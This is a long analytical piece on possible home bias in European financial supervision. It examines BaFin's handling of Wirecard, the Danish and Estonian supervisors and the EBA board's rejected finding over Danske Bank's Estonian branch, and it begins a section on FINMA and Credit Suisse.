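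| January to April 2019 | The *Financial Times* reports forged contracts in Singapore, then doubtful partners | BaFin bans short selling and files a criminal complaint | BaFin has FREP examine the accounts for the first half of 2018 |

BaFin had some reason to distrust the early critics. Several were short sellers, who profit when a share price falls and so stand to gain if an accusation alarms investors. In 2008, people at the shareholders' association had bet on a fall in Wirecard's shares. The Zatarra report set a target price of €0.00, and the shares fell by more than a fifth the day it came out. In December 2018 Munich prosecutors asked a court to penalise its publisher, the short seller Fraser Perring, for market manipulation. The court closed the case in 2020 as a less serious one. By late August that year the shares were trading below one euro.

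The authorities did little to follow up the accusations, which could be true even if the critics making them stood to profit. In September 2016 a whistle-blower wrote to FREP about money that Wirecard claimed its payment business was owed. The group's accounts showed equal debts to others, but those debts did not seem to appear in the subsidiaries' books. That December, FREP closed its examination of the 2014 accounts without finding an error. When *Manager Magazin* printed much the same accusation two months later, FREP asked Wirecard for a breakdown and decided within days that there was nothing concrete. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market supervisors, published the main outside assessment of the case. Its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) records that FREP's internal report left the €250 million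 unexplained.

BaFin read FREP's reply and agreed. In an internal memo of March 2017, BaFin noted that accounts do not break any rule by failing to explain a business intelligibly. That may be legally correct, but a supervisor that could not understand how a company made its money arguably had reason to look again.

### Two tiers and one supervised bank

German law gave a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), the primary responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts. BaFin could request an examination if it saw concrete signs of an error, but it could take one over only if the company refused to cooperate or disputed the result, or if BaFin had substantial doubts about FREP's work. Germany created this system after accounting scandals at the American company Enron and the German company Flowtex, hoping to combine private expertise with state enforcement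 powers. Austria was the only other EU country with a similar system.

FREP had about 15 examiners and an annual budget of roughly €6 million, and it depended on what companies chose to show it. The accounting firm KPMG later spent half a year on Wirecard alone, reportedly using 40 people and charging around €10 million. BaFin's own financial reporting team had ten full-time posts, six of them for reviewing accounts.

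The rule on substantial doubts worked badly because BaFin could not doubt FREP's work without knowing what FREP was doing. ESMA found that BaFin neither asked for nor received precise enough information to judge, partly because of confidentiality rules. Lawyers disagree about whether BaFin could have stepped in anyway. The German parliament's research service argued that it could, while an expert opinion BaFin commissioned argued that it could not. Langenbucher and colleagues, one of whom sat on BaFin's supervisory board, say that a takeover would have been unprecedented and "courageous".

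Banking supervision would have given BaFin much more power over Wirecard. BaFin may inspect a bank without any special reason and enter its premises. It had these powers over Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary whose German licence was valid across the EU under the passport, but not over the parent company. A parent comes under banking supervision if it counts as a financial holding company. BaFin and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had jointly decided, most recently in 2017, that Wirecard's parent company did not. Jakubeit thinks they applied the narrow legal definition correctly. Langenbucher and colleagues add that the law also allows investigations of a company that owns a large stake in a bank, so BaFin may have had some power to investigate the parent. Officials were still unsure how to classify Wirecard on the day it filed for insolvency.

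When Wirecard's shares were in turmoil, BaFin had much stronger tools for pursuing traders suspected of market manipulation than for checking the company's books. In manipulation investigations, it could demand documents, hear witnesses and, under certain conditions, carry out searches and seizures.

### The ban on short selling

On 30 January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that a Wirecard accountant in Singapore had used forged and backdated contracts. The shares fell from €167 to €108 within two days. BaFin opened an investigation into market manipulation on 1 February, and the finance ministry later said the regulator had looked "in all directions", including at Wirecard.

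BaFin then took one step that exposed Wirecard to scrutiny and another that helped it. On 15 February BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. FREP had chosen the accounts for the whole of 2018 four days earlier, because of the same articles. On 18 February BaFin banned anyone from opening or increasing a net short position in Wirecard shares for two months, the first time it had done this for a single company. The request to FREP stayed confidential for more than a year, so the public saw only the ban.

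European law allows such a ban if it is proportionate and something threatens financial stability or market confidence. BaFin wrote in its order that short sellers had attacked Wirecard in 2008 and 2016 with the help of negative media reports. It added that short positions had grown since 1 February, and again since 7 February, and that the investors holding them came "in particular from abroad". BaFin saw a risk that uncertainty about Wirecard would spread to the whole market. It did not claim in the order that the newspaper's story was false.

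Two other authorities considered the ban in advance. The Bundesbank, which had no formal say, told BaFin that it did not support the measure because it saw no sign of general market uncertainty. ESMA, which had to give an opinion, approved. Langenbucher and colleagues quote ESMA as treating the fall and the volatility as a threat to confidence if they "have not been caused by the release of fundamental information". But nobody had yet checked whether the *Financial Times* had released such information about Wirecard, and if its report was true, the price fell because the market was working properly.

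BaFin had a further, unpublished reason, which came out through a parliamentary inquiry. A lawyer for Wirecard had told Munich prosecutors that Bloomberg journalists were demanding €6 million and would otherwise join the *Financial Times* in its negative reporting. The lawyer had no credible witness. The prosecutors apparently passed the story on without checking it, and BaFin seems to have relied on it heavily. Jakubeit concludes that Wirecard probably made it up.

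This tip is the best argument in BaFin's favour, since a supervisor does not expect prosecutors to send it untested claims from the company under suspicion. But BaFin also knew that the claim had come from Wirecard's side, and it could have believed the blackmail story without banning short selling. Langenbucher and colleagues point out that a brief suspension of trading would have calmed the market without favouring buyers over sellers. By stopping only short sellers, BaFin probably kept the price too high for anyone who bought in those months. Some investors may also have assumed that BaFin had private information clearing the company.

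### The complaint against the journalists

BaFin filed a criminal complaint on 10 April 2019 against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers, on suspicion of market manipulation. By then it was hard to argue that the Singapore story was invented. Police there had raided Wirecard's offices in February, and in March prosecutors said they were investigating eight of its subsidiaries. Wirecard itself had admitted some accounting errors on 26 March, though it said they affected only €1.5 million of turnover in 2017.

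One version of the complaint makes sense even if the article was accurate, because journalists who tip off traders before publishing may be helping them to abuse the market. Jakubeit accepts that BaFin could still have suspected this in April. Munich prosecutors dropped the investigation of the journalists in September 2020.

BaFin was already suspicious of foreigners before the Singapore articles. After the Zatarra report of 2016, it told the finance ministry that the suspect traders were mainly Israeli and British citizens and shared "a rather homogeneous cultural background". It thought they might form an insider ring. Nationality is poor evidence of a conspiracy, and the remark suggests that officials had begun to see criticism of Wirecard as an attack from outside. It is also one of the few pieces of inside evidence about their attitudes.

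### Waiting for KPMG

While BaFin pursued the critics, the *Financial Times* moved on to the three partners, with articles in March, April and May 2019. The partner business was at the centre of the fraud, but neither BaFin nor FREP extended the examination to it until October. By then the newspaper had published internal documents listing 34 customers of one partner. Eight had already ceased trading when Wirecard recorded business from them, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner.

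Wirecard then hired KPMG to investigate, and FREP decided to wait for the results. According to the *Financial Times*, only one FREP examiner was working on the case. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify most of the profits from 2016 to 2018. It found €85 million from the partners in accounts at Wirecard's own bank, but no bank statements for the €1 billion supposedly in escrow. Wirecard announced that KPMG had found no evidence of forged accounts.

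BaFin now investigated Wirecard for possible market manipulation over this announcement, asked FREP for another examination, and reported the company to prosecutors on 2 June. Prosecutors searched Wirecard's offices three days later. Yet in May BaFin had twice reviewed FREP's work and found no reason for substantial doubts. EY finally checked with the banks that were supposed to hold the escrow money, and on 16 June it told Wirecard that the confirmations were forgeries.

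### ESMA's peer review

The European Commission asked ESMA to investigate on the day Wirecard filed for insolvency. A committee of ESMA staff and experts from BaFin's counterparts in other countries did the work in a few months. It looked only at the supervision of financial reports, so it did not judge the short-selling ban that ESMA itself had approved.

| ESMA's expectation | BaFin | FREP |
|---|---|---|
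| Adequate resources | Fully met | Fully met |
| Independence | Partially met | Fully met |
| Choosing the right accounts to examine, 2015–2018 | Largely met | Partially met |
| Choosing the right accounts to examine, 2019–2020 | Fully met | Fully met |
| Thorough examinations, 2015–2018 | Not applicable | Partially met |
| Thorough examinations, 2019–2020 | Largely met | Largely met |

"Partially met" is harsher than it sounds, because ESMA uses it for severe deficiencies that leave some material risks unaddressed.

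The first row is surprising, given FREP's size. ESMA found that both bodies had adequate resources for routine checks of accounts and for their roles in the Wirecard case, but that neither could add much capacity in an emergency. FREP had not used up its budget for special examinations, which fell from €700,000 in 2016 to €400,000 from 2018 onward. So a shortage of money does not explain the failures before 2019, though FREP could hardly have carried out an investigation on KPMG's scale.

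ESMA saw a "heightened risk" that the finance ministry had influenced BaFin, but no concrete evidence that it did. The ministry oversees BaFin and appoints its executive directors on renewable eight-year contracts. BaFin sent it at least 17 reports on Wirecard, three in 2016 and the rest in 2019 and 2020. Some described measures before BaFin had taken them, which gave the ministry a chance to object. BaFin acknowledged that this level of reporting was unprecedented and attributed it to the exceptional importance of the case. It seems to have sent most of the reports on its own initiative, though the ministry requested some. ESMA could not see a full record of telephone calls, and an official might well have chosen to apply pressure by telephone, so the lack of concrete evidence is only limited evidence that the ministry did not interfere.

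ESMA also criticised trading by BaFin's staff. A very small proportion of those in the market abuse team with access to inside information had traded Wirecard securities between 2018 and mid-2020. Nobody in the team responsible for financial reports had traded them, but BaFin kept no up-to-date record of what its employees owned. Jakubeit notes that Wirecard was the share traded most by BaFin staff as a whole, as it was among German private investors. In January 2021 BaFin reported one employee to prosecutors for selling Wirecard products on 17 June 2020, the day before the company disclosed the suspicious bank confirmations. These trades created conflicts of interest, but they are weak evidence of a cover-up, because staff who bought the shares presumably believed in the company.

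ESMA's main criticism of the years from 2016 to 2018 was that, despite the warnings, FREP did not select Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, and BaFin did not ask it to. Part of the failure came from relying on the German press. FREP's media committee read five German publications, and BaFin's daily press summary covered foreign newspapers only in exceptional cases. Teams inside BaFin also failed to pass on articles and at least one complaint. But BaFin must have known something of the British reporting, because a *Der Spiegel* article that it forwarded to FREP in May 2016 mentioned it. Twelve days before forwarding the article, BaFin had asked FREP to put Wirecard in the group of riskier companies from which FREP drew its sample.

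Both bodies rejected much of this. BaFin replied that FREP was independent and had the larger budget, so it was reasonable to rely on FREP's work instead of repeating it. Once FREP had confirmed in writing that it had considered the article in *Manager Magazin*, BaFin saw no legal basis for demanding another examination. BaFin also said it could not report a crime to prosecutors based on press articles alone, though it had told them about the 2019 articles. It thought the reviewers had overlooked how mixed the coverage and the analysts' opinions were at the time.

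FREP argued that European rules were aimed at finding errors, and that it was not equipped to uncover a fraud run by top managers. Prosecutors' main witness had dated the decision to start the fraud to late 2015, after the year covered by the accounts FREP had examined. FREP also defended its judgement by saying that Wirecard was widely regarded as "a flagship of the German Fintech innovation". FREP meant this as an excuse, but the statement comes close to an admission that the company's reputation affected how seriously examiners took the accusations.

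### Longing for a champion

In October 2020 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a committee of inquiry, which reported in June 2021. The committee obtained files and testimony that ESMA could not. Parties on all sides criticised the auditor but disagreed about the political explanation. In a joint dissenting opinion, three opposition parties, the Free Democrats, the Greens and the Left, partly blamed a German longing for a national champion in digital business. The governing parties did not make this interpretation a finding of the committee.

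Wirecard was a national champion in the ordinary sense that the German government treated it as worth helping. Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke up for its plans in China on a visit to Beijing in September 2019, months after the Singapore raids. Her support does not show that anyone told BaFin to protect Wirecard, and BaFin had imposed its short-selling ban seven months before the trip.

Jakubeit makes the fullest academic case for home bias. EU countries share most of their capital-market rules but enforce them separately, and they compete economically, so each supervisor has a reason to go easy on domestic companies. That reason is stronger where the government controls the supervisor. In a 2007 study of financial supervisors, the German authority scored 47 per cent for independence, against an average of 68 per cent. Jakubeit thinks BaFin interpreted what it heard to fit a story about foreign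 speculators, and considers the speed of its 2019 measures the strongest sign that it never seriously examined the allegations. But Jakubeit finds too little evidence that Wirecard had captured BaFin, and warns that a theory about incentives cannot show whether BaFin's managers knowingly protected the company.

The argument fits the facts, but so does a less political explanation. BaFin had dealt with profit-seeking critics of Wirecard twice before, and prosecutors had just supported its view of the second case. Officials who already believed that critics were attacking Wirecard for profit might have kept believing it even if the company had been small and obscure. As with Iceland's FME, there is no comparison with less admired companies, because ESMA examined no other company's files and Jakubeit's study covers only Wirecard.

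### Courts, reforms and the call for a European supervisor

Investors sued BaFin for their losses and failed. German law provides that BaFin acts only in the public interest, so an individual investor can normally claim damages only if officials abused their office, which is a much stricter test than carelessness. In January 2024 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, let a Frankfurt appeal court's decision against an investor stand. The outcome does not show that BaFin judged Wirecard well, but it means BaFin has little to fear from investors if it misjudges another company.

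The government replaced BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, in 2021 and banned staff from trading most financial instruments. A law passed that year ended the two-tier system. Since January 2022 BaFin alone has been responsible for checking listed companies' accounts, with powers to carry out forensic investigations. ESMA had written its recommendations assuming the two tiers would remain. It left those still relevant, including stricter limits on reporting to the ministry, for a follow-up review published in 2024.

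Jakubeit argued before the reform that stronger powers would not be enough, because BaFin would have been just as reluctant to use them against Wirecard. BaFin still answers to the finance ministry. Jakubeit therefore wants a single European supervisor for capital markets, modelled on the European Central Bank's supervision of large banks. Langenbucher and colleagues propose something similar, perhaps limited to the thousand or so largest listed companies, with national authorities as branches that report to a central office. Their main reason is that a scandal in one country damages trust in the whole European market, and a national supervisor has little reason to consider that harm. They would keep national branches because company and insolvency law still differ between countries, and local officials know their own country's law best.

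Jakubeit claims that a European supervisor would be immune to home bias by definition. This is true of bias towards one country, but Wirecard shows that a European supervisor can still depend on a national regulator's account. ESMA, a European body, approved the short-selling ban on the basis of what BaFin told it. A central supervisor would need its own investigators to do better. It might also come to regard a company as a European champion.

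inFranken.de's *Wirecard* reports that the criminal trial of Wirecard's managers began in Munich in December 2022 and has lasted more than 300 hearing days. The court plans to give its verdict on the former chief executive, Markus Braun, and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027. Prosecutors will first request sentences, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026), and Braun has asked for a whole day to speak. Braun says another manager, Jan Marsalek, who is still on the run, deceived him. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug* reported in September 2026 that the judges had called this defence baseless.

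### Credulity in one direction

BaFin knew of detailed accusations against Wirecard from 2016 on, and by April 2019 it knew that authorities in Singapore took them seriously. It did not know that the €1.9 billion was missing, and no evidence suggests that it knowingly covered up a fraud.

BaFin could have done more, within limits. At any time from 2016 it could have pressed FREP for another examination, though that small panel, relying on Wirecard's documents, might well have missed the fraud again. The market manipulation law offered a stronger route because it covers false statements by companies as well as by their critics. Until June 2020, BaFin had used that law mainly against people who said something was wrong. That month it used the law against Wirecard, and prosecutors were in the company's offices within days.

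The charge of favouritism is stronger against BaFin than against Iceland's FME, because weak powers can explain why a supervisor does nothing but not why it acts for one side. BaFin gave weight to an unproven claim from Wirecard's lawyer, yet wanted more than press reports before acting against Wirecard. It also complained about the journalists after police raids had supported their story. Comparison with other authorities gives more mixed evidence. Singapore's police investigated the company within days of the first article, but they had local evidence and criminal powers. The Bundesbank opposed the short-selling ban, while ESMA approved it. Foreign analysts and an American rating agency also trusted Wirecard, though they had no loyalty to Germany. BaFin most likely believed what it told the public, and found it easier to believe because the company was German and successful and its critics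 were mostly foreign. The ministry may have given BaFin direct orders, but this is unproven.

Much of the harm fell on people a German supervisor had reason to protect. Wirecard had been a favourite of German private investors, and *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (Stuttgarter Zeitung, 2026) reports that about 50,000 shareholders will probably get nothing. If BaFin had dispassionately weighed only German interests, it would have wanted the truth about Wirecard as early as possible.

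## Denmark's supervisor, Danske Bank's Estonian branch and a vote among peers

Experts from other national supervisors helped ESMA write its critical review of BaFin in 2020. But in 2019, the heads of the EU's national bank supervisors rejected by a large majority a finding against two of their peers, both of which took part in the vote. Staff at the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates these supervisors, had concluded that the Danish and Estonian authorities broke EU law while suspicious money was flowing through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank.

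Unlike the Landsbanki and Wirecard cases, the Danske case allows a comparison between home and foreign supervisors, because Denmark's and Estonia's both watched the same branch for years. If loyalty to a national champion made the Danes lenient, the Estonians should have been stricter, since they were dealing with the same customers and had roughly the same warnings.

### Money from outside the Baltics

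Early in 2007, Danske bought Sampo, a Finnish bank with a subsidiary in Estonia. It turned the subsidiary into a branch the next year, which made Denmark the main supervisor of the branch's solvency. About 3,500 of the customers Danske took over came from outside the three Baltic countries, mostly from Russia and other former Soviet states. Such customers carry a high risk of money laundering, in which criminals pass money through accounts and companies to hide where it came from.

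Between 2007 and 2015, about 15,000 customers from outside the Baltics received some DKK 1,500 billion (about €200 billion, or €13 million per customer) through Danske Bank's Estonian branch and paid out about as much again. Denmark's financial supervisor, the Danish FSA (2019), takes the €200 billion figure in its report on the case from a law firm that Danske hired. The firm concluded that a large part of these payments was suspicious. No one has established that the full €200 billion was dirty money, although press reports often describe it that way.

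Danske's head office could see little of these payments because the bank never connected the branch's computer systems to the group's and did not compensate with closer controls. The department that handled most of this business had roughly 10,000 customers. The branch reported 653 of them to Estonia's financial intelligence unit, which collects reports of suspicious payments, while the unit itself asked about 1,007. Some staff were apparently helping the customers. Danske later reported 42 employees and agents to the unit, and Estonian authorities arrested ten former employees in December 2018.

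### Warnings from Moscow and Tallinn

Russia's central bank wrote to the Danish and Estonian supervisors in June 2007, a few months after Danske bought the business. Guarascio's *Supervisors ignored Russian warnings over money laundering at Danske* describes the letter, based on a leaked EBA document. The letter alleged that the bank's clients, many registered in places such as Britain and the British Virgin Islands, were receiving billions of roubles a month from Russian shell companies, with no real trade behind the payments. The central bank suspected tax evasion and money laundering.

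The Danish supervisor raised the matter with Danske. The bank's head of legal affairs, who was also responsible for preventing money laundering, and its chief auditor replied that there was no problem. The supervisor passed this on to Estonia. The Estonian supervisor had inspected the subsidiary that spring and ordered stricter checks on new customers from outside the Baltics. It went back in 2009 and concluded that the branch's measures met the highest international standards.

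Officials had some reason to be wary of a letter from Russia's central bank in 2007, when relations between Russia and Estonia were tense. But the central bank was unusually well placed to recognise a Russian shell company, and it was complaining about money leaving its own country.

In 2012 the Estonian supervisor became worried about the branch's number of foreign customers and contacted its Danish counterpart, which again asked Danske about it. This time the Danish supervisor found Danske's first answer unsatisfactory and got a detailed description of the branch's controls. After reviewing that description, it told the Estonian supervisor that having so many customers from risky countries might be a problem, but that the controls were satisfactory on a preliminary view.

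A second Russian letter reached Estonia in February 2013, with a list of suspicious customers. It alleged that the branch had helped to launder more than $3 billion in 2011 and 2012 alone. The Estonian supervisor contacted Copenhagen again, and Danske referred to the description it had sent the year before. The Estonians also checked the listed customers and found no significant breaches, but they remained concerned and considered an inspection.

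In July 2013 one of the two foreign banks that processed the branch's international payments said it wanted to stop. In December the head of the branch's markets department warned an executive in Copenhagen about possible money laundering. Danske's internal auditors and an outside firm confirmed the serious deficiencies he had described. Yet at a strategy seminar in June 2014 the chief executive warned against leaving the Baltic business too quickly, and the bank did not examine its past transactions until autumn 2017.

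Estonia's supervisor inspected the branch twice in 2014 and wrote a report of more than 300 pages. Danske followed its orders to replace the local managers and close the department for foreign customers, the last of whom left in January 2016.

### What it cost the bank

In 2017, after newspapers traced large money-laundering schemes from Russia, Moldova and Azerbaijan to the branch, the Danish supervisor began investigating how Danske's top management had handled the affair. The bank sent the supervisor about 4,000 pages. In May 2018 the supervisor issued eight orders, which required changes, and eight reprimands for past failings. It did not report Danske to the police because it had seen prosecutors struggle with mismanagement cases after the financial crisis and thought a conviction unlikely. It also found no grounds for removing any manager.

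The supervisor's chairman from 2016 to 2018 had been Danske's chief financial officer, responsible for preventing money laundering. He stayed out of the meetings on the case, and the decision criticised his work at the bank, so he is unlikely to have softened it. Still, if a former executive of a country's largest bank chairs its supervisor, the country may have few experts who can judge the bank independently.

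Other authorities went further. In February 2019 Estonia ordered Danske to close the branch. In December 2022 the bank pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiracy to commit bank fraud. It had misled American banks about the branch's customers so that they would process the branch's dollar payments. Danske agreed to forfeit about $2 billion and at the same time reached a settlement with Danish prosecutors that included a separate penalty.

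The contrast somewhat exaggerates the Danish supervisor's leniency. American prosecutors had criminal powers and four more years of evidence. The Danish supervisor also reopened its investigation after Danske's lawyers published their findings in September 2018. But in its May 2018 decision, before any outside authority had penalized the bank for what had happened, it asked for better management and imposed no fine.

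### Whose job it was

The Danish FSA maintains that Estonia was responsible for supervising the branch's measures against money laundering. It argues that European law gives this task to the host country, and the Danish government's legal adviser agreed. Estonia also did this work in practice, inspecting the branch four times between 2007 and 2014, and did not need Danish permission to act. Denmark's role was to supervise the group's capital, liquidity and overall management, taking Estonia's findings into account. The Estonian supervisor accepted most of this division in a joint statement of May 2018, but the statement also made the home supervisor responsible for checking that the bank applied its group-wide rules against money laundering.

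By February 2019 the Danish and Estonian supervisors were arguing in public. After Denmark released two of their old letters, the Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon (2019), objected that the selection was misleading and described several more. It pointed out that a home supervisor may inspect a foreign branch at any time, provided it informs the host supervisor first. It added that Estonia could not have prevented a Danish inspection and would have welcomed one.

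The letters partly support both sides. In April 2013 the Danish supervisor offered to contribute to an Estonian inspection, and it says it repeated the offer several times. In February 2014 the Estonians sent the Danes an inspection plan and asked for comments. The Danes thanked them and said they hoped to receive a summary of the results. When the Estonians announced another inspection that April, they again asked for comments, and their files contain no reply. The Danish supervisor says nobody asked it to attend.

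The two positions are legally compatible, because Estonia had the duty to inspect and Denmark had the right to. But the Danes had used that right for another purpose. Their inspectors visited the branch in 2009 and 2011 to examine its loans, and after the first visit the supervisor made it set aside much more money for losses, so neither distance nor respect for the host had kept them away. Bad loans could weaken Danske and were clearly Denmark's concern under the law, while laundered Russian money seemed in those years to threaten hardly anyone in Denmark.

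Sharing the work also reassured each supervisor. The Danes trusted the Estonian inspections, and the Estonians turned to Copenhagen for answers that came from Danske's own managers. Neither arrangement would have uncovered what employees in Tallinn were hiding.

### The two supervisors compared

Both supervisors knew from 2007 that the branch had risky customers, but neither knew how much of the money was suspicious. Each time the Danish supervisor received a warning, it asked the bank, which was a poor way to find out. It pressed for details in 2012, but later acknowledged that Danske's answers had not always been accurate, in several cases because the bank had not checked the facts thoroughly before replying. Both supervisors could have done more with the powers they had. In the Wirecard case, by contrast, BaFin could not readily examine the parent company's accounts.

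For the years up to 2013, the comparison with Estonia weakens the case that the Danish supervisor favoured Danske Bank. The Estonian inspectors had no Danish champion to protect and much better access to the branch, yet they praised its controls in 2009 and cleared the listed customers in 2013. If they made the same mistake without a patriotic motive, favouritism is not needed to explain the Danish one. The comparison is imperfect, because deposits from foreign customers were a large business in the Baltic countries and Estonia may have had its own reasons not to disturb it.

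From 2014 on, the two supervisors behaved differently. Estonia's supervisor forced the department to close, and in February 2015 it told the Danish supervisor what its inspections had found. The branch's problems then seemed to be over, but it was still unclear why managers in Copenhagen had let them go on for so long, and Denmark's supervisor was responsible for finding out. It issued its decision on this more than three years later, after the press had revived the subject. The delay is the best evidence of home bias in the case, though a supervisor with about 1,400 institutions to check for money laundering might also have considered a closed department a low priority.

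No depositor lost money. The harm fell mostly outside Denmark, on the victims of whatever crimes had produced the funds, who are hard to identify, and, if the Russian central bank was right about tax evasion, on the Russian treasury. Almost none of the harm fell in Denmark before the scandal broke, so a supervisor that considered only Danish interests had little reason to look closely unless it foresaw the damage to Danske's shareholders and the country's reputation.

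### Four alleged breaches

The European Commission asked the EBA in September 2018 to investigate both supervisors. The EBA can examine whether a national authority has broken EU law, though it does not supervise banks. If its staff find enough to open a formal investigation, a panel of the EBA's chair and six board members, all from countries not involved, decides whether to propose a finding of a breach. The full board, made up of the heads of the national supervisors, then decides by simple majority. If the board agrees, the EBA recommends what the authority should do to comply.

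The EBA opened its formal investigation on 18 February 2019. Its minutes from that month record that a call for candidates for the panel "did not generate any interest" (EBA, 2019), so the EBA had to find members another way.

The panel nonetheless proposed a draft that found four breaches between 2007 and 2014. According to Agence Europe's *Inaction of European Banking Authority in Danske Bank case under fire*, the draft found that the two supervisors had failed to cooperate as they should, that each had broken anti-money-laundering law, and that Denmark had also broken the general banking directives. So the EBA's staff and panel evidently did not accept that money laundering at the branch was Estonia's responsibility alone. Guarascio reports that they thought the supervisors had neither worked together effectively nor taken proper action separately, despite visible signs of risk. The staff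 and panel acknowledged that both supervisors had changed course from 2015.

### One vote in favour

The board met in Paris on 16 April 2019. According to the minutes in EBA's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), the Danish and Estonian members spoke first, arguing that the facts did not support the conclusions and that the draft interpreted the law unreasonably broadly. The board then discussed the recommendation and voted, and the minutes record only that it did not approve it. The EBA (2019) announced the decision the next day in a two-sentence press release.

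The minutes contain no count. The EBA released the voting record in October 2021, and Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021) reports it as follows:

| Vote | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| For the finding | 1 | France |
| Against | 13 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
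| Abstained | 12 | Among them Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom |

MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) lists the same countries for and against, and reports that the remaining 14 abstained or were absent. The figures agree if two of the 28 voting members were absent.

The Danish and Estonian votes did not decide the outcome, as the Danish FSA (2019) pointed out in a statement soon afterwards. Without them, the draft would still have lost by 11 votes to one. The other votes are more revealing, because at most one of the seven panel members who had put the draft forward can have voted for it. Jo Swyngedouw, the interim chair who presented the draft to the board, was also Belgium's voting member, and Belgium voted against it.

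At the same meeting the board approved a second term on the EBA's management board for Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish supervisor. This was routine business, and nobody has suggested it was part of a bargain. But it shows that the members judging the case were colleagues who work together all year, elect each other to posts and may one day face an investigation themselves.

### The board's reasons

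*Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), a letter from the EBA to the Commission, explains that members accepted, with hindsight, that both authorities had failed in their supervision. Many did not think the failings broke the law, because a breach requires a "clear and unconditional" rule and they considered the relevant duties too vague. If a directive requires supervisors to cooperate closely without specifying how, it is hard to say when a slow or trusting supervisor has broken it.

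Members also objected to judging conduct from 2007 to 2014 by later standards, and some disputed the facts. Many thought that the two authorities had cooperated well and that countries had interpreted their duties differently in good faith. Some felt that the draft relied too much on information from a third country, evidently Russia. Some panel members complained that the tight timetable had given the panel too small a role in assessing the replies from Denmark and Estonia. Others would have preferred a peer review or a report on lessons learned, which could criticise a supervisor without accusing it of breaking the law.

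The objection about vague duties is serious. Even the Commission, which had asked for the investigation, later said the case raised questions about how to hold supervisors accountable under directives that set only minimum standards. The argument about cooperation is less convincing. The authorities wrote to each other regularly, but the draft's criticism was that their letters achieved so little. The doubts about the Russian information are weaker still, since by 2019 Danske's own lawyers had found much of the branch's business suspicious.

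One member, presumably the French one, replied that the procedure was not a criminal trial and would lead only to recommendations for better supervision. This probably understated the consequences. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national courts must take such recommendations into account, and that people harmed by the breach can rely on them when they sue the state. Members could not have foreseen that ruling, but they had some reason to be careful.

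Another remark in the minutes supports a less generous reading. Members observed that one could make similar criticisms of other supervisors whose banks had failed or broken the rules on a large scale. They may have said this to avoid singling out two authorities for a common weakness, or because they expected to be criticised next. Pervenche Berès, a French member of the European Parliament who had led its work on reforming the EBA, said that national authorities wanted to bury the scandal and protect each other.

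### Lobbying and secrecy

In *EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented* (2021), the European Court of Auditors reported written evidence of attempts to lobby the panel's members while they were still deliberating. The auditors do not name the bank, but the EBA had carried out only two such investigations, and its board had rejected only the one about Danske. They do not name the lobbyists either, although the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, later understood them to be other board members. The law already forbade public bodies to influence board members in their work, but the EBA's procedures did not mention approaches from one board member to another.

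The auditors thought the EBA's staff had investigated thoroughly. They blamed the board, where they found national supervisors too dominant. They also reported that the Commission had asked the EBA to look into two further money-laundering cases. The EBA replied, after 13 months in one case and 26 in the other, that an investigation had no real prospect of success given the earlier decision. The vote thus seems to have protected other supervisors besides the two it concerned.

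The board had been stricter in the other case it decided. In July 2018 it found that Malta's financial intelligence unit had broken EU law in its supervision of Pilatus Bank. In a letter to the Ombudsman, the EBA (2021) cited this as a sign that its board would act when a case deserved it. However, the Maltese unit had no seat on the board, because a different authority represented Malta, while both authorities cleared in the Danske case did have seats. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the evidence against the Maltese unit may have been stronger.

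The same letter defended keeping individual votes secret because the EBA feared that, if votes became public, banks and others at home would press members to take the national side. Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman, disagreed. She wrote in *The European Banking Authority’s (EBA) refusal to grant public access* (2021) that secrecy made pressure from fellow board members more likely, because the public could not see who had given in. She preliminarily found that withholding the records was maladministration, and the EBA then released them.

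O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, dealt with the voting itself in her *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access*, issued in February 2022. The EBA argued that its founding law had given it no way to exclude a member from a vote, and that the Commission had advised it of this while it was being set up. O'Reilly replied that the same law required members to act only in the interest of the Union, so Denmark and Estonia should not have voted. She added that the EBA's own rules had long barred members with a "material" conflict of interest, and she found it difficult to see why a conflict arising from a member's employer should be treated differently.

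Berg told MLex that Denmark had followed the rules of the time, which were like those of most EU bodies. He said the size of the majority proved that there had been no breach. The majority is weaker evidence because its members had something to fear from the precedent.

### New rules and a new authority

Since January 2020, new rules have required a board member with a conflict of interest to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. They apply even when the member works for a different authority in the same country as the accused one, as in the Maltese case. The European Ombudsman considered these rules enough to close the complaint.

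The new rules would have changed little in 2019, when the draft failed because other supervisors would not support it. They prevent supervisors from judging themselves, but not from being lenient with each other. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the main weaknesses in the EBA's decision-making remained, and recommended rules against lobbying panel members.

The Commission responded by moving the fight against money laundering to a new body, the Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which the EU created by law in 2024 and which began work in Frankfurt in 2025. Its executive board, whose full-time members do not run national supervisors, will make decisions about individual companies. From 2028 the authority will directly supervise up to forty of the riskiest financial companies that work across borders. Until then, national authorities still do all the direct supervision, as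 they did when the first Russian letter arrived.

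## Switzerland's FINMA and Credit Suisse

On 19 March 2023 the Swiss government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over the second largest, Credit Suisse, which could no longer survive without emergency loans. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which reviewed the affair for the government, calls Credit Suisse the first global systemically important bank to face imminent resolution. The failure of such a bank could endanger the world's financial system, and resolution is an official restructuring or winding-up. Swiss public bodies made 257 billion Swiss francs (CHF) available for the rescue. A franc was then worth about a euro.

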